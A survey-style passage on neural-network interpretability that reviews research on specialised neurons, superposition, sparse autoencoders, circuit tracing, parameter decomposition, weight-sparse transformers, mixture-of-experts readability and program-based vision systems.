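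The 3.0% overlap across domains isn't negligible either. It means that two lists of 1,000 neurons share about 58, where two random selections would share one. The overlap grows with longer lists. Using the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, Han and colleagues found 14.1% overlap within domains and 10.2% across them. The most specialised neurons are well separated, but many tasks also use a much larger number of shared neurons.

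None of this shows that the parts are readable. The study identifies which neurons matter for two-digit addition, but it doesn't describe what any of them computes or what one group passes to another. Someone who wanted to know why a model got a sum wrong would still have to examine around 2,000 neurons, rather than 2 million, and many of them probably have several unrelated meanings. The study also omits attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, and scores neurons only at the last word before the answer, so it could miss much of how the model processes the question.

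Fodor's prediction that general reasoning would resist division is still open. All three kinds of reasoning separated less sharply than language did, which loosely fits the prediction. But the tasks were short problems with fixed answers, not the open-ended reasoning Fodor had in mind.

### Smaller models give a less tidy picture

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. They showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked out the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the two. When they set these units to zero, the models continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish. When they zeroed the same number of random units instead, the models still produced "jumps over the lazy dog". All ten models they ablated depended on their language units in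 this way.

The method found specialised units for reasoning less often. Comparing hard arithmetic problems with easy ones revealed them in only three of ten models, and comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs revealed them in four. These models had at most 13 billion parameters, and AlKhamissi and colleagues used a single benchmark for each skill, so they may have missed specialisation that was there.

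AlKhamissi and colleagues also say that a model without its language units can't do any task that comes in words, because it no longer understands the question. Han and colleagues found almost the opposite, with scores outside language falling by half a point. But the two groups removed different parts of the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed some of the values that one layer passes to all later layers, choosing those that respond to sentences in general. Han and colleagues removed neurons within the layers, choosing those that help pick the right grammatical form of the next word. A model that handles plurals badly may well still understand a question.

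Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest another reason for the gibberish. A few units in any language model have activations up to 20 times larger than the rest, and selecting units by comparing activity levels tends to pick these. Even storing them imprecisely can ruin a model, so setting them to zero might do general damage unrelated to language. A random selection of units is a poor control for this because it would contain few of the large-activation units.

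Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their tasks test grammar and word meaning, and five test other things people do with language, such as tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from a different version of the problem. On average, these circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of the model's connections.

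Two different grammatical tasks typically shared 15% of their connections, and a grammatical and a non-grammatical task shared 11%, so the overlap gives little sign of a separate language system. The division was clearer when Hanna and colleagues ran one task using only the circuit for another. A circuit for one grammatical task typically recovered 11% of the performance on a different grammatical task, but circuits recovered only 1% to 5% when one task was grammatical and the other wasn't. The grammatical circuits therefore have something important in common, but not enough for one to replace another.

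These results are closer to Han and colleagues' than they seem. A circuit that has to do a task almost on its own must include general machinery as well as specialised parts. All the circuits Hanna and colleagues found share some connections that run through all the layers, and Han and colleagues' longer lists of neurons also overlap a good deal across domains. Both studies found specialised parts in addition to shared ones, and nobody has yet described the interface between them.

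Knowledge has been studied the least. None of the four domains in Han and colleagues' study involves recalling facts, so the study doesn't show whether a model's facts are separable from its reasoning. The closest test is in Hanna and colleagues' study, which compared the circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country a capital belongs to. The two circuits shared 43% of their connections and formed a group separate from the circuits for the grammatical tasks and the other tasks. This is consistent with a separate store of facts, but the two tasks use the same facts in opposite directions, so their circuits would probably overlap even without one.

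## Reading and reusing the parts found in ordinary networks

Han and colleagues damaged a language model's arithmetic by switching off some of its neurons, and left its grammar almost untouched, but nobody yet knows what most of those neurons compute. A separable part helps people understand a network only if they can also understand the part, and it helps more if the same part is used in other tasks. Researchers have looked for such parts in *dense networks*, the ordinary kind in which nearly all weights are non-zero.

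### Three features in two neurons

The main obstacle to reading a dense network is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with three features and two neurons. Suppose the features are "the text is in French", "it mentions a dog" and "it contains a number". The layer gives each feature a direction in its two activations, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

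- French: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- number: (−0.5, −0.87)

For a French text with no dogs or numbers, the activations are 1 and 0. To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two. It then sets negative totals to zero, so it reads all three features correctly.

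If a French text mentions a dog, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the next layer reads both features at half strength. If a text has all three features, their directions cancel, and the next layer can't distinguish it from a text with none.

These errors are rare if the features are rare. If each of the three features appears independently in one text in 100, two or more appear together in about three texts in 10,000. A layer with one neuron for French, one for dogs and none for numbers would make a mistake in one text in 100.

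Neither neuron has a clear meaning by itself. The first is at −0.5 for both dogs and numbers. The invented network that counted cats and dogs also had mixed neurons, but its two directions were at right angles, so a rotation could separate them completely. No rotation can do that here, because two dimensions can't fit three directions at right angles. Shi and colleagues use the word "superposition" only when directions overlap in this way.

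### Variables and modules

A line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Olah points out that someone who reverse engineers a compiled program has no variable names, and has to work out where each variable is in memory and what it represents. Superposition makes this harder because the variables share memory. Olah prioritizes meaningful variables over modularity. Knowing the features would even provide a kind of modularity, since each weight would connect two features and a reader could consider it by itself.

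Olah grants that the opposite view comes naturally, because modularity often determines whether everyday code is easy to follow, and people can only understand a large system in small pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) start from modules in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They reason that if a network used all its mechanisms equally on every input, nobody could divide it into functional units.

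Han and colleagues found something like modules without knowing the variables, and the modules are still unreadable, which fits Olah's view. But knowing the variables isn't enough to make the reading length short. Researchers at Anthropic extracted about 12 million working features from one layer of the model Claude 3 Sonnet. At one line per feature, a list of them would be more than a quarter as long as the Linux source code, so a reader with a particular question needs some way to ignore nearly all of it.

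Individual weights are also hard to consider on their own. In a 2025 report that Shi and colleagues review, Olah and others argue that the weight between two features includes a contribution from every other feature whose direction overlaps with theirs. For one feature in a small language model, this interference was similar in size to the real connections, so ignoring the small weights wouldn't remove it.

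### Extracting features

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used to find the missing curve detectors, try to undo superposition. Researchers train each one on the activations of a single layer:

1. The autoencoder checks the activations against a long list of candidate features and gives each one a strength. Most strengths are zero.
2. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results, to rebuild the original activations.
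3. Training adjusts the features to make this total as small as possible:

squared error of the rebuilt activations + penalty × sum of the strengths

The penalty keeps the list of active features short. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it.

The penalty can also make the labels wrong. Shi and colleagues describe a feature from the language model Gemma 2 2B that responds to words beginning with S, but not to the word "short". A separate feature responds to "short", and activating both would incur the penalty twice. If the direction for "short" already includes the fact that the word begins with S, that feature alone can produce exactly the same rebuilt activations as the two together. Researchers call this *absorption*. Anyone who trusted the label "begins with S" would be wrong about "short". Making the description shorter has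 made it less reliable to read, as with the shop routine that handled both sales tax and night pay.

Convincing labels are also easy to get. In one control experiment, researchers froze the directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. A language model could predict from the labels when these features would be active almost as well as it could for a normal autoencoder, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90. When researchers edited features to change a model's answers, trained directions did much better than random ones on one test and no better on another. So a label that matches the examples is weak evidence that the network uses that feature.

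### Tracing one answer

A list of active features doesn't show how the network gets from them to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to trace the steps. In a language model, attention heads carry information between words, and blocks of neurons called *MLPs* process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a large set of features that imitates the MLPs. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP output there and in every later layer. For each prompt, they then did the following:

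1. They replaced the MLPs with the transcoder and added corrections so that the result matched the original model exactly.
2. They fixed which words each attention head looks at.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the weight between them.
4. They removed the features and connections that mattered least to the answer.

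What remains is an *attribution graph*. In one example, the model has to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, after the letter N. The graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying D, A and G, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

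This description is short because they grouped similar features by hand. Removing the less important features typically shrinks a graph tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Birardi and Paulo likewise report in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that circuits from cross-layer transcoders contain thousands of features and other nodes even for short prompts.

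Much also remains unexplained. Without the corrections, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original model on 50% of prompts, in a test that excluded the easiest ones. With the corrections, 39% of the influence on the answer passed through them, and nobody knows what they represent. Anthropic's researchers also traced answers in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and judged that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call this hard to quantify. These figures all date from 2025, but Shi and colleagues' survey of September 2026 still relies on them.

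Features can still greatly reduce the number of parts someone has to read. In another study that Shi and colleagues review, about 100 features accounted for most of a small model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the circuits the researchers then interpreted were even smaller, and scored only 0.21 on a scale where 1 means the full ability.

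### Splitting up the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders describe a network through a second network that imitates it, whereas *parameter decomposition* splits the original weights. A layer's weights form a matrix, which turns one list of activations into another. The method expresses this matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which measures the input along one direction and adds a multiple of another direction to the output. For example, a component might subtract the second activation from the first and add three times the result to the second output. If the activations are 5 and 2, the difference is 3 and the component contributes (0, 9).

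Any matrix can be split like this in countless ways, so researchers need further conditions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the current approach, in which the components have to add up to the original weights, the network should use only a few of them on each input, and each component should be as simple as possible. It worked on toy models but took a lot of computation. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this version to a layer of the language model GPT-2 small.

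In 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a whole language model for the first time, apart from the tables that convert between words and activations. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active components, of which the model needs 205 on average for each word or piece of a word.

Bushnaq and colleagues also added a stricter test of which components the model needs. Suppose one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a careless method would classify both as unnecessary, but removing either one alone would change the score. They therefore require that the unneeded components be removable in any combination, and train the decomposition against an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say this seemed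 important for finding the right components and casts some doubt on the subnetworks other methods find.

Their own decomposition only partly passes the test. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, with 0 meaning no change. The adversary moved them by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 25 after 160 steps. Even without an adversary, a version of the model that used only the components marked as needed was only about as good as the original model had been 12% of the way through its training.

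Many of the components are readable, at least roughly. Two components in the second layer together detect "it" followed by a form of "be", as in "it is". They span several attention heads, so a researcher who studied one head at a time could easily miss them. But each component consists of at least 1,500 numbers, so 205 of them contain more than 300,000. People understand these components through labels and examples, as with an autoencoder's features, and rarely by reading the weights.

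Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, save computation by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs. They studied how a 12-layer model completes two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They found components specific to each line, then swapped the directions that two pairs of components write to. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its other predictions hardly changed. The method was not trained to make such edits possible, so this is good evidence that they understood what those components do. They acknowledge, however, that memorised abbreviations are an easy case.

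Two other groups have decomposed larger models, mostly by working on one matrix at a time. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a matrix with components that each read from and write to only a few activations. The idea comes from *weight-sparse networks*, which have very few connections from the start. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) ties each component to a feature in the activations, so that the component applies only when the feature is present.

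Cao and colleagues tested readability by asking a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated another. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model was right 57% of the time for components from Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, but only 22% of the time for components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which was designed for a much smaller model and may need different settings. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, because it didn't reliably help. As a result, their components give less assurance that the rest of the matrix doesn't matter, though they are easier to label.

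| Work | Date | Largest model | What was decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability in Parameter Space* | January 2025 | Toy models | Whole model |
| *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* | November 2025 | GPT-2 small | One layer |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | April 2026 | 67 million parameters | All layers |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey | July 2026 | 85 million parameters, not counting word tables | Parts used on two prompts |
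| Yan and colleagues | August 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | One matrix (all layers in GPT-2 small) |
| Cao and colleagues | September 2026 | Qwen-3-8B | One matrix (all layers in GPT-2 small) |

GPT-2 small is therefore about the largest model that any work in this table has decomposed in full. Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many parameters.

### One circuit in two tasks

If every task had its own circuit, an explanation of all the circuits would be about as long as a description of the network itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether two tasks that look quite different use separate circuits.

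In the first task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert are at school and that Robert gives a ring to somebody, and it has to output "Matthew". Earlier researchers had found the circuit for this in GPT-2 small, and Merullo and colleagues found it also in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Some attention heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. *Inhibition heads* then pass on a signal to ignore the repeated name, and *mover heads* copy the other name.

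In the other task, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. Many of the same heads detect that "pencil" appears twice, and many of the same mover heads copy the answer. In between, *content gatherer heads* pass on which object the question is about, so their signal directs attention towards a word instead of away from one. Of the 32 heads that matter most in at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) matter in both.

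That is far more than the 12.9% overlap Han and colleagues found between tasks in the same domain, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-2 Medium has a few hundred heads, while Han and colleagues' models have over a million neurons. Two tasks can also share a head but use different parts of it. In addition, Merullo and colleagues chose tasks they expected to need similar steps. They note that the known circuit for another task, picking a number greater than a given one, shares essentially nothing with the circuit for names.

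A reader can't learn what a part does from one task alone, because it may have a different effect in another. The inhibition heads are active in the colour task too, but there they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one, and slightly harm the answer. A reader who knew them only from the name task would have expected them to help. GPT-2 Medium got 49.6% of the colour questions right. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave as it does with names, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

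Later studies have found shared parts in some cases and not in others. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews work in which the circuit for names still worked on reworded prompts, but with extra connections. It concludes that researchers shouldn't assume a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting. Its own experiments found partial reuse between tasks, but all the answers were "yes" or "no", so the tasks might share only the steps that produce those words.

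Parameter decomposition gives a more detailed view. In the four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 77 components for the two Python lines. About 32 served both lines, 18 only the numpy line and 19 only the pandas line, with no clear match for the rest. Another component is active on the indentation at the start of lines in CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, but not on indentation in Python. Removing it harms the model's predictions only for CSS. A programmer would probably write one indentation routine for both languages.

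One component can also do unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some components seemed to take part in two different computations, depending on whether the activations were strongly positive or strongly negative along the direction the component reads. They added a training penalty meant to split such components. A label based on only one of the two jobs would be wrong whenever the component did the other, and a reader might not find out until such an input came up.

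### Modules that people can swap but not read

Software engineers have divided trained classifiers into reusable parts without trying to make the parts readable. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026) summarises a series of papers in which they split a network into one module for each class it recognises. A network for handwritten digits would become ten modules, one per digit. The engineers could recombine the modules or swap one for another without retraining, and the accuracy matched the original network's. They began with simple networks in 2020 and later did the same for image and language networks. In a translation model, they could add a language by adding a module.

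These modules can be separated, and their interfaces are short. A module for the digit 7 takes an image and outputs whether it looks like a 7. Inside, it is still a mass of weights, like the "fur" leaf in the earlier chain from dogs to pixels. An engineer who finds that a classifier confuses 7s with 1s can replace the faulty module, but can't read its weights to find out why the confusion occurs.

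The modules are also reusable in a narrower sense than Merullo and colleagues' mover heads. An engineer can use the module for 7 in any classifier that needs to recognise 7s, but having one module per class doesn't gather the steps that several classes share, such as finding a straight stroke, into one place. A reader who wants to understand all ten digits might have to work out those steps ten times.

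### Messages between parts

Someone reading a network also needs to know what its parts pass to each other. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, Ruthenis argues that networks must contain specialised modules, as software does, and that these modules must exchange messages in consistent formats.

Ruthenis compares two modules to a customer ordering a sculpture from an artist. If there are only a few possible sculptures, the customer can identify one by number. If there are too many to number, the customer can list properties, such as how many people the sculpture shows and what expression each has. In both cases, the numbers or properties must mean the same thing in every order. Someone who learned the format could therefore read every message in it, including messages about sculptures nobody had ordered before. Changing a message between modules should also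 have fewer side effects than changing weights.

One reader, who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, the part of the MySQL database that stores and retrieves data, disputed the premise that working software has clean modules. One InnoDB function that runs in almost every query that looks something up is more than 1,500 lines long and refers to hundreds of variables, yet it probably works quite correctly. Over 20 years, programmers had improved it by using whatever combination of existing variables gave the right result. The reader expected neural network training to work the same way, with a neuron using any other neuron that had helpful information unless the network's design prevented the connection.

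Another commenter answered that 1,500 lines are a small part of the whole database, which may still be modular. Code comments divide the function into five phases, and each condition uses perhaps four to eight terms rather than hundreds. This fairly answers the claim that the code has no structure, but it is less reassuring about how much someone has to read, because phases that share hundreds of variables don't have short interfaces. A trained network also has no comments marking its phases.

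The design of current language models doesn't force narrow interfaces between their parts. Each layer adds its output to a shared set of activations, the *residual stream*, and every later layer can read all of it. This is closer to Parnas's division by steps, where the modules shared data directly in memory, than to his division by hidden decisions.

Training can still produce a consistent format where nothing enforces one, and Merullo and colleagues' repair is some evidence of this. Once they adjusted the inhibition signal in the colour task, the mover heads responded to it as they do in the name task, so the signal apparently means the same thing in both.

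Cao and colleagues have traced links in the same circuit between components of the weights. They score a link by how much two components are active together and how well the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. In GPT-2 small, components in two earlier heads that respond to repeated names were among the highest-scoring inputs to an inhibition head. But their decomposition of that model has 442,368 components, or almost 100 billion possible pairs. A short list of the strongest links would work as an interface only if the remaining links had little combined effect, and nobody has yet shown that for a whole model.

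## Systems built or trained to have readable parts

Ordinary training does not limit how many connections a network uses, which is one reason people find so many links to check afterwards. Developers can set a limit in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with language models that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They allowed every weight at first and gradually reduced the number allowed, until about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models.

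Sparse autoencoders instead limit how many features are active at once. Each active feature can still affect thousands of others. Zero weights rule out most of those effects. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that they also rule out the interference that makes individual weights in dense networks hard to interpret.

### Two circuits in a weight-sparse network

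Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with every other part of the network held at its average activation. The circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing one of the sparse model's circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged its performance on the task.

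One circuit closes strings. Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit has 12 nodes, which are neurons or channels that each carry one number, and nine connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
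2. When the string is about to end, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from there to the current position.
4. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

A programmer would probably solve the problem in much the same way. The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Someone who wanted to know what else these parts do would have only 32 more connections to examine.

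A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel is active at every opening bracket. An attention head averages this channel over all the text so far, and another head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the channel is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 everywhere else. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.1 for a plain list and 0.2 for a nested list, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, so the model would be expected to produce one closing bracket instead of two.

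Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the full model. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a plain list twice. The error on long lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability. Successful predictions like these are about the strongest evidence an interpretation can have, because they concern behaviour that the original examples didn't show.

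The bracket circuit is much less isolated than the one for strings, though. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out other neurons and channels that have another 1,217 connections. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

### What weight sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a researcher-day. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier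 model. They also say that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparser training wouldn't help.

Using sparse models to explain existing dense models might take less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect, so the method is promising but not yet a way to read dense models.

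Finding a circuit by choosing which parts of a model to delete can also create a behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes.

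In another test, the model had to finish sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The two names always had opposite genders during the search, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. That shortcut gives the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender, but the full model still gave the right one an average probability of 81%. Many of the 100 searches Drori ran found circuits that failed almost completely on these same-gender sentences.

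Drori blames the search method and says the results have little bearing on weight-sparse training itself. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit is fairly safe from this criticism because predictions based on it held in the full model. Most of the circuits behind the 16-fold figure haven't been tested this way.

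### Describing one weight at a time

Both studies began with a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, began with a single weight and asked whether a short description could say when it matters in any text the model might see. They tested weights from the models' MLPs as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
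2. Show those passages to a language model, which writes 100 short Python functions. Each is a guess about where the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where the function is true, and measure how much of the damage this undoes. Then restore it only where the function is false.
4. Keep the best function and test it again on ten new stretches of text.

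The score is:

score = the smaller of (share of damage undone where the function is true) and (1 − share undone where it is false)

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.0004, restoring it only at *import* and *from* undoes 90% of that increase, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, so it is 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. A function that was always true would score 1 without explaining anything, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rejected any function that was true at more than half of all positions.

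The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. To pass the strict test in the last column, a weight needed an average score on the ten new texts that was high enough and clearly better than chance.

| Model | Same text | One new text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
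| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and were trained on the same stories. The dense model's rate falls from 13.2% to 1.5% as the test gets harder, so most of its descriptions had matched coincidences in the text.

Even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights failed. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed. Some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that the functions couldn't express, such as "this phrase refers to a person", because the functions tested nearby words. Changing the language model that wrote the functions moved the (non-strict) pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models stayed in the same order. The true share of weights with a clear role could therefore be well above 15%.

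A passing description says when a weight matters, such as at *import*, but not what it does, such as which next words it makes more likely. The descriptions also form a list, so even with a function for each of the tens of thousands of non-zero weights in these models, a reader would still have to work out how the weights combine. In one case, a neuron that seemed to detect numbers had nine incoming weights with separate descriptions, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Together these descriptions are more precise than the neuron's label, but they take longer to read.

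### Mixtures of experts

Many of the largest language models are already divided into parts. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has many small networks called *experts* in place of one large MLP. A *router* scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Developers adopted this design to save computation, since a model may use only 2% to 15% of its parameters on each token. If the experts turned out to be readable, the readability would come without any loss of accuracy.

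Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, think the experts in mixture-of-experts models are largely readable. They tested how well single neurons could identify 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, in 12 models. One neuron in an expert was often nearly as good as a large group, while dense models usually needed several neurons. OLMoE, which uses a billion parameters per token, did better on this test than a related dense model that uses seven billion. Models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token also had clearer neurons.

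This comparison somewhat favours the experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues tried every expert in every layer and kept the best. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router may have done part of the work of recognising the concept.

They also had a language model label hundreds of whole experts. The labels suggested that the experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), rather than in broad subjects like biology.

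In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, partly from the same OLMoE model. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted all such features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features should fall into one group if it had a single subject, and into about 16.6 groups if the features were random. The average was 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They conclude that an expert handles a collection of mostly unrelated things, much as a neuron does in superposition.

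They offer two reasons why training might produce this. Unrelated topics rarely appear together, so they can share an expert without much interference. Developers also penalise routers that overuse some experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few topics, the router can avoid the penalty only by spreading each topic over many experts.

Expecting exactly one group is a strict standard, because with only 50 groups for all text, a subject like medicine might cover several. A single operation, such as finishing a list, could also look scattered if it occurs in recipes, contracts and code. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to. But a short label is not enough to predict when an expert will be used. On gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues' longer descriptions, which combine several features, scored 0.49 at predicting this, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based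 on which tokens the expert usually receives.

Developers can also choose each expert's specialty in advance. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, by AlKhamissi and others (2025), has four experts in each layer, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, modelled on four networks in the human brain. Removing one expert substantially lowered scores on tests of its specialty, and the complete model did at least as well as comparable models on reasoning tests, so choosing the specialties in advance doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But with only four experts per layer, each one is still a large network, and its internal workings are as hard to read as before.

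Naming an expert for a role also doesn't guarantee that it performs only that role. Some models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text, have one expert for information the inputs share and others for information found in only one input. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) points out that experts with different roles may still learn largely the same representations. The names would then mislead a reader about which expert produced an answer.

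### Visual programs that call networks

A language model can instead write the top of the hierarchy as ordinary code. VisProg and ViperGPT, two systems from 2022 and 2023, answer questions about images this way. If someone asks how many more chairs a room needs for everyone to sit down, a program in this style might be:

```
people = find(image, "person")
chairs = find(image, "chair")
answer = max(0, len(people) - len(chairs))
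```

Anyone who knows a little programming can check this reasoning and use it to locate errors. Suppose there are six people and four chairs, but the program outputs 3. The reader can look at the two lists and see that `find` returned only three chairs.

The explanation stops there because `find` is a trained neural network. Like the fur detector, it is an unreadable leaf, and its failure to detect the fourth chair depends on millions of weights.

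Later systems mostly keep this arrangement. In *Concept-RuleNet*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues describe the approach as "pairing black-box perception with interpretable symbolic reasoning". *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision Language Programs* (2026) favours a similar combination because models that recognise patterns well can still reason badly about them. The division makes sense as engineering, but it improves the reasoning, which was already the easiest part of vision to read.

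Coding agents have made the boundary harder to see, because they can look at an image before writing the program and then put what they saw into the code as fixed numbers. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) tested for this by rerunning each successful program on a different image from the same kind of task. By this test, 61% of the successful programs by Anthropic's Claude Code measured what they needed from the pixels, compared with 35% for OpenAI's Codex. The rest relied on coordinates, colours or other values the agent had already worked out. Such a program may be readable and contain no call to a network, even though a network did the visual processing before the code was written.

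### Programs without networks

A program avoids unreadable leaves altogether only if it works from raw pixels or text with no network inside it. Poesia and Sampaio did this for handwritten digits and also tried small grey pictures of clothing. Their clothing program got 88.5% right, against 90.9% for the better of two neural networks. Decision trees on the raw pixels got 88.3%, so the generated functions, up to 1,000 of them, added almost nothing. The language model generated them without access to the pictures, and had only the category names from which to predict what would distinguish a shirt from a coat.

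The functions did better at telling AI-written text from human text, and two of the most useful ones measured surprisingly superficial features. People's texts tended to use either curly or straight quotation marks throughout, while AI texts often mixed them. People also put more of their text in parentheses. These rules are easy to read, so people can see that the detector's success depends partly on typing habits that could change at any time.

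In *ScaFE* (Wang and Ye, 2026), a language model searched the medical literature and wrote functions that measure the colour, texture and shape of scars. The functions were meant to distinguish keloids, which grow beyond the original wound, from another type of raised scar that doesn't. The language model was given no patient photographs, only summaries of how well its functions worked. On photographs from a hospital not used in training, the resulting program averaged 81.0% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for the best competitor, a network trained on biomedical images and text. Guessing would get 50%.

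The dataset had only 600 photographs from three hospitals, so the neural networks had little training data, while the language model could draw on published medical knowledge. With hundreds of thousands of labelled photographs of scars, the networks might well outperform the generated code. Still, the code did better than the neural networks the researchers tried on a real visual task.

Both programs use *random forests*, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Poesia and Sampaio's forests had 500 trees with up to 50 levels each. Here the lowest-level parts are readable but the rule that combines them is not, which is the opposite of the problem with visual programs.

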